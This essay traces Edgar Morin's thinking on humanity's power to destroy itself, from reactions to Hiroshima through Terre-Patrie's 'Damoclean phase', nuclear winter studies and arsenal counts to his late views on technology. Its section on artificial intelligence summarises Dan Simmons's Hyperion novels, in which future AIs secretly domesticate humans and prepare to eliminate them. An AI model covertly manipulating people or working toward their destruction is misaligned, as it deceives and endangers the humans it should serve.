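# Edgar Morin on Humanity's Power to Destroy Itself, from Hiroshima to Ukraine

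## Morin and the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1992

Edgar Morin (1921–2026) was a French sociologist and philosopher, best known for "complex thought", a method for studying problems that cross the borders between academic subjects. He also believed that humanity acquired the means to destroy itself with the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and has lived under that threat ever since. He considered self-destruction possible but did not predict it. *Terre-Patrie* (1993), which he wrote with Anne Brigitte Kern, contains the best-known version of this idea. It calls the years since 1945 the "Damoclean phase", after the sword that hung over Damocles.

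Morin was born in Paris and joined the Resistance as a young man during the German occupation. "Morin" was his Resistance name. According to PrivacyTools' *Edgar Morin*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, he introduced himself at a meeting in Toulouse as "Manin", after a character in a Malraux novel, and his comrades misheard it as "Morin". He was also a communist. In the foreword to his book *La Voie*, Morin (2011) recalled that he had thought he was fighting for the emancipation of all humanity as well as for France. According to a later copy of the Wikipedia entry, also titled *Edgar Morin*, the party expelled him in 1951 over an article in the weekly *L'Observateur*, and he entered the CNRS, France's national research organisation, the same year. Morin dated his break with communism to 1950 in an interview that the CNRS magazine printed as *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe*. The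 two dates need not conflict, since he may have given up on communism before the party expelled him.

In that interview he explained complex thought through the Latin *complexus*, meaning woven together. He argued that specialists divide knowledge into closed compartments, and that a large problem cannot be seen from inside any one of them. His first important book, *L'Homme et la mort* (1951), accordingly studied attitudes to death through biology, prehistory, psychoanalysis and poetry as well as religion. He set out the general principles in *La Méthode*, a six-volume work that took him nearly thirty years. One principle that bears particularly on war and weapons is that every decision is a bet, because an action starts to interact with its surroundings as soon as someone takes it and may end up far from what that person intended. Morin died on 29 May 2026, aged 104, as Boursorama reported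 in *Mort d'Edgar Morin, monument centenaire de la vie intellectuelle française* (2026).

### How France received Hiroshima

French newspapers presented the bombing as a scientific triumph. Wattel (2024) examines their front pages in *Le souffle d'Hiroshima*, a study of French writers, artists and scientists in the atomic age. *L'Aurore* announced "une révolution scientifique" on 7 August 1945, and *Le Monde* ran almost the same headline a day later. The Catholic daily *La Croix* wrote of a discovery of incalculable scope. In *Le Figaro* of 11 August, the novelist François Mauriac assured readers that the women and children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had not died for nothing.

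The communist daily *L'Humanité* was among the warmest in welcoming the bomb. It called the bomb the most sensational discovery of the century, scoffed at the Vatican for disapproving of it, and even denied the effects of radioactivity. A few days later it gave its front page to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the party's most famous scientist. He dealt with the destruction in one sentence, then compared the bomb to dynamite, which in his view had built more than it had destroyed. He also claimed credit for France for the first principles. He had some grounds for this, since in May 1939 he had filed three patents on nuclear energy, the third of which, on explosive charges, expressly covered weapons of war.

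In October 1945 General de Gaulle set up an atomic energy commission with Joliot-Curie as its high commissioner, and the Communist Party backed it enthusiastically. Wattel notes that the communists continued to want a French atomic industry because they thought the country's prestige depended on it. Their position on the bomb changed, however. By 1950 Joliot-Curie was the public voice of the Stockholm appeal, which branded anyone who used an atomic bomb a war criminal, and that April the government dismissed him from the commission. A party member of Morin's generation would have heard the atom praised as a conquest in 1945 and the bomb denounced as a crime five years later.

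Albert Camus immediately disagreed with other editorial writers. In the former Resistance paper *Combat* on 8 August, he wrote that "la civilisation mécanique vient de parvenir à son dernier degré de sauvagerie" (mechanical civilisation has just reached its last degree of savagery). Sooner or later, he argued, people would have to choose between collective suicide and an intelligent use of science. He found it indecent to celebrate a discovery whose first use was destruction on such a scale. He wrote that he would be glad if the bomb frightened Japan into surrender, but the only conclusion he was willing to draw was the need to plead harder for a real international society, in which the great powers would have no more rights than the small ones.

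Few famous thinkers followed Camus. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, counts him and Jean-Paul Sartre as the early philosophical voices on the bomb. Wattel is less impressed by Sartre, who waited until October 1945 to write about it, and then only in a short article in the back pages of his new journal. The French text that comes closest to Morin's later claim is by the Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier, in the review *Esprit* in January 1947. Mounier wrote that humanity had until then been condemned to have a future. Now that it had the power to blow up the planet, it would have to choose one, and the easy choice was suicide. Morin had read Mounier's articles as a teenager in the 1930s, but it is not known whether he read this one.

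Mounier also tried to explain why the bomb had drawn so little reaction in France. The French had just lived through four years of terror of their own, and the explosion was far away. He suspected there was also some sulking about being left out of a great scientific event.

In the United States the warning came sooner and in blunter terms. Norman Cousins, the thirty-year-old editor of the *Saturday Review of Literature*, began writing "Modern Man Is Obsolete" on the night of the announcement and published it on 18 August 1945. According to the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*, he wrote about the fate of the human species, with little concern for whether the United States had been right to drop the bomb or how it would affect relations with the Soviet Union. He argued that the "complete obliteration of the human species" would now be a constant threat, because science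 had leapt centuries ahead while conscience and understanding had hardly moved. He thought most wars came from scarcity, which the world could now overcome, and he called for a federal world government to replace national sovereignty.

Cousins feared a future danger, since nobody in August 1945 had an arsenal that could end the human race. Ten years later, the Russell–Einstein manifesto gave a more concrete basis for the same fear, a hydrogen bomb estimated to be 2,500 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Still, within two weeks of the bombing, Cousins had published most of what Morin later thought about it.

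Morin spent 1945 in Germany, where he was a lieutenant in the French occupation army and lived in Landau with his wife, Violette Chapellaubeau. In 1946 he left the army and returned to Paris to work for the Communist Party. No reaction of his to Hiroshima from 1945 is known. Delorme (2018) draws on his papers, which are held at the IMEC archive in Normandy, and a letter or notebook there may record one. Without such evidence, there is no reason to assume that he shared Camus's view, or that he shared *L'Humanité*'s because he was a party member.

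In the foreword to *La Voie*, Morin later listed the experiences that had shaped his thinking about humanity as a whole, but he did not include Hiroshima. He named, among others, *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Dostoevsky, the death of his mother when he was ten, the Resistance, and long stays in Latin America.

### *Arguments* and the "planetary era"

The foreword instead describes philosophical influences on Morin. From 1957 to 1962 he ran the journal *Arguments*, which he remembered as an intoxicating adventure. Kostas Axelos, a Greek-born philosopher who worked in Paris, sat on the editorial board. Morin wrote that through Axelos he discovered and adopted the notion of a "planetary era", which came from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Morin already knew of Heidegger, having put him in touch with the review *Fontaine* in the late 1940s.

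Heidegger used the word "planetary" in an argument about technology, whose way of ordering things spreads until it covers the earth. Morin turned it into the name of a historical period. His planetary era begins around 1500, with the conquest of the Americas and Vasco da Gama's voyage, and connects all parts of the world. Because he saw the fates of all peoples as already tied together, he could later treat the atomic bomb, which threatened everyone at once, as a new stage in a long history.

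The September 1958 issue of *Arguments*, *La pensée anticipatrice*, deals with science fiction and thinking about the future. In a collectively signed opening editorial, the editors complained that people need only a few months to digest the incredible and find it normal. They wrote that this had already happened with nuclear energy and Sputnik, as it had with electricity, the aeroplane and the cinema. "Nous sommes entrés dans une époque de mutation générale de la vie humaine," they declared (we have entered an age in which human life is changing in every respect).

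The editorial's complaint is about dulled imagination, and its mood is closer to excitement than to dread. It contains no warning that humanity might destroy itself. Elsewhere in the issue, the critic Fereydoun Hoveyda quotes Morin in praise of science fiction, as a "cinémascope de l'esprit" that stretches our dreams to the scale of the cosmos. The planetary theme also appears in the issue, where one contributor expects cybernetics, "thinking" machines and electronic brains to extend a great but dull power over the whole surface of the planet.

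André Breton and the surrealists had stated the darker view plainly in Paris a few months earlier that year. When Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, came to lecture at the Sorbonne on 18 February 1958, they handed out a leaflet against him and his colleagues. They wrote that the human species now faced complete destruction from the bombs or from radioactive waste, and they told readers to boycott lectures that glorified the atom. A collective editorial is weak evidence of what any one editor thought, but it would be hard to find the beginnings of the idea of the Damoclean phase in this one.

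Morin built on the planetary idea in two books. *Introduction à une politique de l'homme* (1965) proposed "anthropolitique", a politics that takes the planetary era as its setting and deals with the basic dimensions of human life. *Pour sortir du XXe siècle* (1981) added the term "planetary iron age" for the violent condition of that era, in which peoples depend on one another but are still at war, and a companion phrase, the "prehistory of the human mind". Morin drew up this chronology himself decades later. By the same account, he became convinced only in the 1990s that the world was heading for very probable catastrophes.

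### Cuba, 1962

As Morin remembered it, nuclear war came close to him personally only once, between *Arguments* and the first of those books. In October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, he was in hospital in New York. His friend Stanley Plastrick told him every day that an atomic bomb might annihilate the city. At the last moment the two sides reached a compromise, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Morin wrote of the "anguish that gripped me" in those days.

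The story is plausible and fits what Morin said elsewhere about spending much of 1961 and 1962 in the Americas. But it comes from *On the Edge of the Abyss* (Morin, 2022), an essay of 9 March 2022 on the Russian invasion of Ukraine. He was a hundred years old, and he told the story because he felt himself on the brink again. It is therefore good evidence of how he saw 1962 in 2022, but weaker evidence that the crisis changed his thinking at the time. The 2011 foreword mentions his Latin American journeys of 1961 and 1962 but not the crisis.

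### The first statements in print

The earliest printed statement found so far in which Morin links the bomb to human extinction is an aside in an interview from the early 1970s. The Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans was interviewing prominent thinkers about *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study in which a team at MIT used a computer model to warn against unchecked economic growth. The interview with Morin was in print by 1973 in a Japanese collection, *Seicho no genkai o meguru sekai chishikijin 71-nin no shogen*. A Spanish edition, Oltmans's *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, followed in 1975.

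Oltmans asked whether scientists could show the way out. Morin thought not, and compared modern scientists to biblical figures. Einstein had been a Moses, warning humanity. Oppenheimer was already a Jeremiah, lamenting that the men in power had produced an atomic bomb that put humanity at risk of extinction. By the 1970s, scientists had been reduced to Job on his dunghill, looking at what their marvellous inventions had done to the species. Morin mentions extinction here when describing Oppenheimer's grief, but his main point is that scientists have lost their authority.

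When Morin spoke for himself in that interview, he was mainly concerned with ecological danger. He told Oltmans that everyone knows the arms industry threatens life, but nobody had suspected that the industry of peace could do the same. The comparison with arms production, a familiar danger, makes the ecological one easier to grasp. Morin worried that nobody controls economic growth and that people had possibly already poisoned the living system they depend on. He did not mean pollution, much of which he thought engineers could clean up. He thought humanity's decline might come suddenly or take years. In response he wanted a new kind of world society, which he admitted was both the only realistic solution and the least realistic one.

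In the preface to *Science avec conscience* (1982), which Wattel quotes, Morin called the atomic scientists "infirmes omnipotents" (all-powerful invalids). He wrote that science has managed to dominate the world and, in doing so, "risque de l'anéantir et de s'anéantir elle-même" (risks annihilating it and itself). He described science as brilliant and revolutionary, but also blind, drunk and staggering. This is close to his later idea of techno-science, a self-driving process that nobody controls.

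Morin may well have written about the bomb earlier. Likely places are his contribution to the 1958 issue of *Arguments* and the books of 1965 and 1981, since a politics for the planetary era could hardly ignore the bomb for long. In the passages of the 1970s and 1982, he does not treat August 1945 as the start of a new age, whereas Cousins had done so within days and the German philosopher Günther Anders did so in the 1950s.

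## The argument of "Terre-Patrie", 1993

*Terre-Patrie* gave August 1945 an importance that Morin's known earlier writings had not. Its first chapter is a short history of the planetary era, in which conquest, trade and finally two world wars tie the continents together. Morin and Kern (2003) write in *Terra-Pátria*, the Portuguese edition, that the Hiroshima bomb brought the planetary iron age into a Damoclean phase. The iron age continued after 1945, but a war between some peoples could now kill everyone, including those who had no part in it.

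Morin and Kern wrote that fear of nuclear destruction ran high from 1945 to 1962, the year of the Cuban crisis. The balance of terror between the two blocs then dulled the fear, but it revived in the decade before the book. By 1993 the United States and Russia were cutting stockpiles that, according to Morin and Kern, could destroy humanity several times over. The cuts did little to reassure them, because they thought the weapon was spreading to more states and becoming smaller. They believed that "paranoid" states already had it and that mad dictators and terrorist groups soon would. They concluded that humanity would from then on live with the possibility of annihilating itself.

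They then added a second Damoclean threat, which they dated from the ecological alarm of 1970–1972. Chapter 3, which also circulates in Spanish as Morin and Kern's *La agonía planetaria*, traces that alarm to the biologist Paul Ehrlich's announcement in 1969 that the oceans were dying and to the *Limits to Growth* report of 1972. Disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl followed, and then planet-wide problems such as greenhouse warming and the thinning of the ozone layer. The book presents both pessimistic forecasts for the next thirty years and optimistic ones, in which the biosphere repairs itself and population levels off at about 8.5 billion. It does not choose between them and recommends precaution in either case.

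The passage headed "The Damoclean phase" adds the return of deadly disease through sex, evidently AIDS, and then heroin, loneliness and urban violence, through which it says death has gained ground inside the mind. These additions weaken the image of the sword of Damocles, because AIDS and heroin have killed a great many people but neither could have ended the species. The next chapter begins by returning to a double threat, nuclear and ecological, which improves the argument.

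### Crisis and its motor

Chapter 3 fits these dangers into a theory of crisis that borrows its terms from the study of self-regulating systems. Negative feedback cancels a deviation, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback enlarges it, as when each side in an arms race builds more missiles because the other has. Morin and Kern identify a crisis by growing uncertainty, the failure of negative feedback and the runaway growth that takes over. Dangers and opportunities both increase during a crisis.

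"Terre-Patrie" describes a world in 1993 where nobody could forecast the future with any confidence, and where population, industry and techno-science were growing without control. It argues that humanity faced mortal dangers but also had an opportunity, because awareness of those dangers might itself prompt people to act.

"Terre-Patrie" lists the "balance of terror" among the regulators that had recently failed. Many people in 1993 were glad to see it go, and the book does not praise it either. Its first chapter points out that wars and upheavals continued throughout the Cold War. The book argues only that the balance had held the two blocs in check, whether or not it deserved credit for preventing a nuclear war, and that nothing had replaced it. "Failure" is still a strong word, because the American and Russian arsenals faced each other in 1993 even though the division of the world into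 two camps had ended.

The theory also explains why the book calls the condition of the planet an "agony". Morin and Kern use the word for a struggle in which the symptoms of death and birth are hard to tell apart. They had in mind the two world wars, a third "cyclone" whose shape nobody could yet see, and the threats humanity had created for itself. They considered three outcomes: a general cataclysm, a long planetary Middle Ages with a few sheltered islands, or a metamorphosis into a humanity that acts as one. They gave no probabilities, though they described the metamorphosis as possible and not yet probable. The conclusion, published in English translation as *From Homeland Earth; A New Manifesto For The New Millennium* (Morin, 2018), states that "the worst is not yet certain, and the game is not yet over".

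Morin and Kern call techno-science the axis and motor of the planetary agony. Science produces new techniques, which make new science possible. Together they drive industrial growth, which increases the need for both. In Morin and Kern's account, techno-science produced the communications that connected the world as well as the weapons and pollution that threaten it. It also spreads a way of thinking suited to machines, in which specialists handle parts of a problem and nobody is responsible for the whole. They use nuclear weapons to illustrate the effect on democracy, because the technology excludes citizens, members of parliament and even ministers from any decision to use them.

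"Terre-Patrie" also describes Hiroshima as an alliance between two kinds of barbarism, an old one of hatred, cruelty and fanaticism and a new one that is anonymous, cold and bureaucratic. It sees the same alliance at Kolyma (the Soviet labour camps) and Auschwitz. This helps to explain why the book treats neither better technology nor better feelings as enough. A peaceful engineer can contribute to a massacre, and a fanatic can use what the engineer has made.

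### A date without a first problem

Morin and Kern concede that techno-science is in one sense the main problem, because it brought about the population explosion and the ecological threat. But they argue that controlling it would not be enough. Techno-science and civilisation depend on each other, and slowing research would not cure poverty or the habit of thinking in fragments.

*Terre-Patrie* describes the world's problems as a polycrisis, in which no single problem ranks above the rest and the "number one" vital problem is the way they are bound together. In its example, people lose faith in the future and turn to nationalism, which disrupts the economy. The disruption helps to break states into smaller ones, which makes the future look worse again. Bellusci (2023), in *A trent'anni da "Terra-Patria" di Edgar Morin*, thinks that later events have borne this out, and lists the financial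 crash of 2008, the pandemic of 2020 and the breakdown of international law in 2022. The list shows that crises kept coming, but one would have to trace the links between them to show that they fed one another, as the theory requires.

"Terre-Patrie" does not treat the bomb as the first problem, which is in tension with the idea that it opened a new phase of history in 1945. Part of the explanation is that an event can divide history in two without causing everything that follows or being the place where a cure should start. A government that wants fewer warheads, for example, may have to begin by addressing a border dispute or a neighbour's fears.

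One can accept that the world's problems have tangled causes and still say that nuclear war deserves attention first, because it allows no second attempt. It could kill on an enormous scale within hours and would cut off every other reform *Terre-Patrie* proposes, whereas poverty and bad schooling leave time for correction. Morin and Kern never quite face this objection, which weakens their remedy.

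That remedy is political. *Terre-Patrie* argues that the nation-state has become too small for planetary problems and remains too large for the particular problems of its citizens. It should survive inside wider associations, first continental and then global, and keep the powers it can use well at its own level. The United Nations would be the centre of this confederated Earth, with a police power to intervene when a state attacks another state or a people. Everyone would hold planetary citizenship, following the precedent of the emperor Caracalla, who extended Roman citizenship across the empire in 212. In an essay for *Le Monde* the same year, reprinted as *La pensée socialiste en ruine* (Morin, 2022), Morin writes that the aim is to "transformer l'espèce humaine en humanité" (turn the human species into humanity).

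The argument from shared danger to shared government needs another premise, because people who face the same danger have a reason to cooperate but also a reason to leave the work to others. Morin and Kern knew this, and they admitted that the planetary public opinion their plan required had not even begun to form. They ended the chapter by asking whether such fine ideas had any chance. More surprisingly, their programme for federating the Earth contains no proposal for the warheads themselves, including who would hold, count or dismantle them.

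### Could a nuclear war end humanity?

The claim that the nuclear stockpile could destroy humanity several times over conflates mass death, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction. Such claims are usually based on scaling up the deaths at Hiroshima in proportion to the explosive power of the world's arsenals, which wrongly assumes that everyone lives in a target city. A serious case for extinction has to be based on the later effects on people far from any explosion.

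Few dispute that a nuclear war would cause mass death. *Deep-time self-identity in nuclear disarmament* (Duguay, 2020) cites a rough estimate of tens of millions of deaths in the first hours, and possibly a billion or more in the following months and years from fallout and famine. The famine would come from "nuclear winter". The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes studies from the 1980s which warned that burning cities could send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight.

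Researchers later repeated the calculation with modern climate models. Coupe and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, assumed that such a war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They simulated this war in one climate model and compared the result with an earlier run in another. Both models produced summer temperatures below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, also cites satellite observations of the 2017 Canadian forest fires, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere as sunlight warmed the soot. These observations support one step in the nuclear winter argument, though they come from forest fires rather than burning cities.

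In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how the cold after a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They modelled how crops and fisheries would respond to the climates produced by six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They then calculated how many calories each country would have once its food stores ran out, assuming that international food trade stopped. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

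The main scientific dispute is over how much soot gets above the weather, because every later figure for cold, harvests and deaths depends on it. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos laboratory, simulated the fires themselves in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, for a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty Hiroshima-sized weapons. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. Their critics replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a target area with too little to burn.

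In 2021 the US Congress asked the National Academies to assess the environmental effects of nuclear war. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided after the resulting report. The committee traced the effects of four plausible wars from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, near the start of this chain, and in human behaviour, near the end, and noted that uncertainty builds up along the way. The committee left out radioactive fallout and called for organised comparisons between models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, it also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. That is sensible advice for planners, but it is less helpful for testing Morin's claim,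 which is about the extreme case.

None of these studies predicts human extinction. Even in the worst estimate by Xia and colleagues, more than a billion people are alive two years after the war, and Australia and New Zealand are among the better-fed countries. Collapse is harder to judge, because the climate and crop models do not represent governments, power grids or panic. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* argues that the long-term effects will depend on how food production adapts, for instance by using foods that can be produced in the cold and dark, and that there is still little evidence on this. Such measures could save very many lives if states could still organise them.

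The book's boldest sentence goes beyond the evidence. A large nuclear war could plausibly kill most of humanity and might destroy industrial civilisation, but nobody has shown that it would kill everyone. The book's second outcome, a planetary Middle Ages with a few sheltered islands, is closer to the findings of the famine studies than the image of the sword of Damocles is, although Morin and Kern were describing a slow decline.

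### Arsenals, spread and the count of the dead

The stockpiles have shrunk a great deal. Duguay puts them at about 30,000 warheads on each side in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual count by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimate 12,187 for all nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026. The direction is less reassuring than the total:

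| January 2026 | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles for potential use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with operational forces | 4,012 |
| On high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100–2,200 |

The total is still falling, but the number of weapons available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year. The last row is the most relevant to the Damoclean image because it gives SIPRI's count of the weapons that crews could launch at short notice.

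The forecast that nuclear weapons would spread was less accurate. In 1993 five states openly had them, and Israel, India and Pakistan had them or could assemble them. India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. North Korea, which first tested in 2006, is the only wholly new nuclear state since 1993. Some countries also gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia by the end of 1996. If North Korea's rulers count as the book's "mad dictators", that half of the forecast was correct, but the weapons have spread slowly, to one new state in thirty-three years.

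No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, and there is no good evidence that any has obtained one, though some have tried. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was interested in nuclear arms before it attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve gas, in 1995, and al-Qaeda looked for nuclear material. Their failure does not make the fear foolish, but "soon" was wrong. The remark about shrinking weapons was also out of date. The superpowers had built very small warheads decades earlier, and in 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow promised to withdraw most of their short-range ones.

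Reliance on other countries' nuclear weapons has spread more clearly. SIPRI's Tytti Erasto told DW that Finland and Sweden, which supported disarmament when they were outside any alliance, had drastically changed their nuclear policies since the invasion of Ukraine and their entry into NATO.

The book gives 72,000 dead and 80,000 wounded for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, but this death toll is too low. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* repeats a common figure of 70,000 dead for Hiroshima alone. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), traces two sets of estimates for the two cities, one of about 110,000 and one of about 210,000. Morin and Kern may have taken an early count for Hiroshima and applied it to both cities. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, which depends on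 what the bomb made possible.

### Anders and the last age

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a former student of Heidegger, had built a philosophy on the same date more than thirty years earlier. He called 6 August 1945 day zero, and in 1958 he dated his Hiroshima diary to year 13 of the disaster. He set out the argument most compactly in theses he wrote for students in Berlin after a seminar in 1959, available in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019).

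Since Hiroshima, he argued, people have had the power to turn any place on earth, or the whole earth, into another Hiroshima. The possibility of extinction therefore defines the age, and only extinction could remove it. This age is the last one, even if it lasts for ever. *La condition atomique*, Grandjean's review of Anders's writings on Hiroshima, explains that people can destroy the weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. The task is to keep the "time of the end" from becoming the "end of time".

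Like Morin and Kern, Anders set Auschwitz beside Hiroshima, as The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) notes, and thought that the bomb had made all human beings neighbours. He rejected a world state because he feared it would become a planetary dictatorship. He wanted states instead to inspect one another and to give up the sovereign right to do things that harm other states. This proposal is more modest than Morin and Kern's confederation and deals more directly with the weapons.

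Morin and Kern disagree with Anders about whether the bomb is the most important problem. Anders thought it a mistake to speak of atomic weapons as part of a political situation, because all politics now takes place within an atomic one. That puts the bomb first, whereas in a polycrisis no single problem comes first. Anders also worried more about the mind. He thought people can produce a catastrophe that they cannot imagine, so he told his readers, in words quoted by The Brooklyn Rail, "Have the courage to be afraid." Morin and Kern likewise hoped that awareness of danger would bring rescue, and cited the poet Hölderlin's line that what saves us grows where the danger is. They added that the rescue might not be equal to the danger.

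Anders would have objected more sharply to the idea of self-annihilation. In a passage that the editors of the theses quote from his main work, he rejected the phrase "suicide of humanity" because it spreads the blame over everyone and so gives an excellent alibi to the few who make the bombs and control their use. The same objection applies to the idea of a techno-science that nobody controls. Governments ordered the bomb, paid for it and chose its targets, and South Africa's government chose to give up its own bombs. Morin and Kern can reply that each of these governments acted under pressure from rivals it did not control. That pressure did limit the governments' choices, but it did not remove their responsibility.

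Morin's word "phase" suggests that the danger can end, as does the hope of leaving the planetary iron age. Yet "Terre-Patrie" also says that the possibility of self-annihilation will accompany humanity from now on, which is close to Anders's view. Disarmament could remove the sword if it stands for the existing arsenals, but nothing could if it stands for the knowledge of how to build them.

Anders was right that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons will last, but the risk that they will destroy humanity need not stay constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a war that ended humanity were one in a thousand every year. The chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 37 per cent, and over longer periods it would fall towards zero. If the yearly risk fell fast enough, however, the chance of surviving indefinitely could remain high. A world without warheads, in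 which inspectors had months to notice anyone rebuilding them, would still belong to Anders's last age. But it would arguably have left Morin's Damoclean phase as far as the bomb is concerned, though the ecological threat would have to be ended separately.

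## From the bomb to other technologies, 1999 to 2026

After "Terre-Patrie", Morin still treated the bomb and ecological ruin as the two main threats, but he gradually added other technologies. When UNESCO asked for his ideas on education, Morin (1999) wrote in *Seven Complex Lessons in Education for the Future* that the twentieth century had introduced two new "puissances de mort" (powers of death). Nuclear weapons could now kill all of humanity, and industry threatened to poison the living environment beyond repair. His ecological warning was stronger than in 1993, when he and Kern had declined to choose between hopeful and gloomy forecasts for the biosphere. He now wrote that technology's unrestrained domination of nature was leading humanity to suicide, though he cited no new evidence for the change.

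Morin still included AIDS and heroin in the essay, but below the two main threats. He also described AIDS as the first of several unknown viruses and noted that bacteria were becoming resistant to antibiotics.

Elsewhere in the essay he thought that human madness had produced a good deal of art and science as well as slaughter, but had never driven the species to extinction. Only two things could do that: the nuclear energy that scientific reason had released, and the growth of technical rationality at the expense of the biosphere. Fanatics had always been willing to kill on a vast scale, but they could not have killed everyone without the work of physicists. By using the word "only", he also excluded any other cause of extinction, which matters for what he later said about computers.

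### Other weapons, and a change of course too late

A few years later Morin wrote an article for *Le Monde* that now circulates in Portuguese as *Rumo ao abismo inevitável?* Its French title and exact date are uncertain, but he mentions al-Qaeda's attacks in Kenya of November 2002 and treats the March 2003 invasion of Iraq as still to come. He added chemical and biological weapons to nuclear ones as products of scientific progress. He thought Hiroshima had been the prelude to a new barbarism that could destroy humanity and, since 11 September 2001, could also bring unlimited terror across the planet.

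Chemical weapons do not really belong on a list of ways to end humanity. A nerve gas kills the people it reaches and then disperses, so an attacker would have to deliver it to every inhabited place. A contagious germ spreads by itself, and a laboratory might make one deadlier than anything in nature. Biological weapons are therefore much more comparable to the bomb, but Morin gave them only a single word. He discussed biotechnology at more length in the UNESCO essay, where he welcomed its medical uses and feared that it would standardise human beings more thoroughly than propaganda ever had, but did not consider that somebody might use it to start a plague.

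At 102, Morin returned to the subject in *Le Monde* on 22 January 2024, with wars under way in Ukraine and Gaza. Morin (2024) wrote in *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée* that scientific and technical progress "est la cause des pires régressions de notre siècle" (is the cause of the worst regressions of our century). He argued that it had made possible the scientific organisation of Auschwitz, the atomic bomb and ever deadlier wars, and that, driven by the thirst for profit, it had also created the ecological crisis.

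Railways and industrial chemistry helped the Nazis run Auschwitz but did not by themselves cause it, since other countries had both and built no extermination camps. Morin's sentence about progress is simpler than his own theory because it leaves out causes he named himself. He blamed profit for the ecological crisis, and in "Terre-Patrie" he had blamed an old barbarism of hatred for Auschwitz.

The column is also gloomier than his earlier work. In 2020 he and Sabah Abouessalam had published a book called *Changeons de voie* (Let's change course). Now he wrote that it seemed too late for such a change ("Il semble que ce soit trop tard"). He did not know whether the state of the world was merely cause for despair or actually beyond hope. He called for resistance either way, and recalled how modestly the French Resistance had begun after the defeat of 1940, when nobody could foresee a reason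 for hope. He urged people to refuse lies and collective hatred, check information, accept uncertainty, and protect or create "oasis" communities with some economic and ecological independence.

Morin's call to resist makes sense even if it is too late to prevent a catastrophe, because people can still limit the damage and behave decently. But the catastrophe then cannot be self-annihilation, which would leave nobody to resist. In the column, Morin expects wider wars, ecological decline and authoritarian rule, and he does not warn of extinction. His programme offers little response to nuclear weapons, because self-sufficient communities cannot reduce anyone's arsenal, and the Resistance he invoked had Allied armies to help it.

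### Artificial intelligence and transhumanism

Morin came closest to linking artificial intelligence with extinction in the UNESCO essay, where he summarised the *Hyperion* novels of the American writer Dan Simmons. In them, artificial intelligences of the distant future have domesticated humans without their noticing and are preparing to eliminate them. But Morin used the story to ask about freedom: whether the "technosphere" would subjugate people or they would learn to live in symbiosis with it. He called this a crucial problem.

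No statement by Morin found so far lists AI as a means of self-annihilation, and the word "only" in the 1999 essay excludes it. In *Mai perdere la curiosità!* (Morin and Mazzeo, 2014), he said that one could imagine intelligent and perhaps conscious robots, like those in science-fiction films, but he attached no particular danger to them. In the 2024 column, published more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, he discussed the harm done by scientific progress without mentioning AI. The English version, *The Progress of Knowledge Has Led to a Regression of Thought* (Morin, 2024), is a ChatGPT translation that Sean Kelly corrected. *Adeus a Edgar Morin* (Marcelo, 2026), a Brazilian obituary, quotes him as saying that his thought would always remain unfinished, but he is not known to have revised the list before he died in May 2026.

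His warnings about computers mostly concern loss of freedom. In March 2022 he told Jordaa and Moyoin (2022) that a future totalitarian system might rest on computerised control of every individual and might partly turn people into machines. He named the instruments as "smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition" in *Polycrises and the quest for a ‘new way’*, an undated Politique Internationale interview given after the invasion of Ukraine. In the 2024 column he wrote that authoritarian regimes with these means of control were already tending to form "sociétés de soumission" (societies of submission), which one could call neo-totalitarian. He named no country and described no particular system, so readers have little to check.

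Loss of thought is an older theme for Morin, and he seldom connected it with AI. The 2024 column takes its title from the claim that more knowledge has produced worse thinking. Morin blamed the barriers between disciplines and a "domination du calcul" (dominance of calculation) in a technocratic world. He did not extend this argument there to people who let a chatbot do their reasoning, though one easily could.

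Morin had a more mixed view of transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology, because part of it attracted him. As a young man writing *L'Homme et la mort*, he had thought that biology might postpone death indefinitely. He gave up the idea after a stay at the Salk Institute in California in 1969–1970, where the biologist Leslie Orgel explained death to him as an accumulation of errors as information passed from DNA to proteins. Much later another biologist, Jean-Claude Ameisen, told him that the book's first edition had been right. In 2014 Morin thought it would be good to live to 120 in reasonable health.

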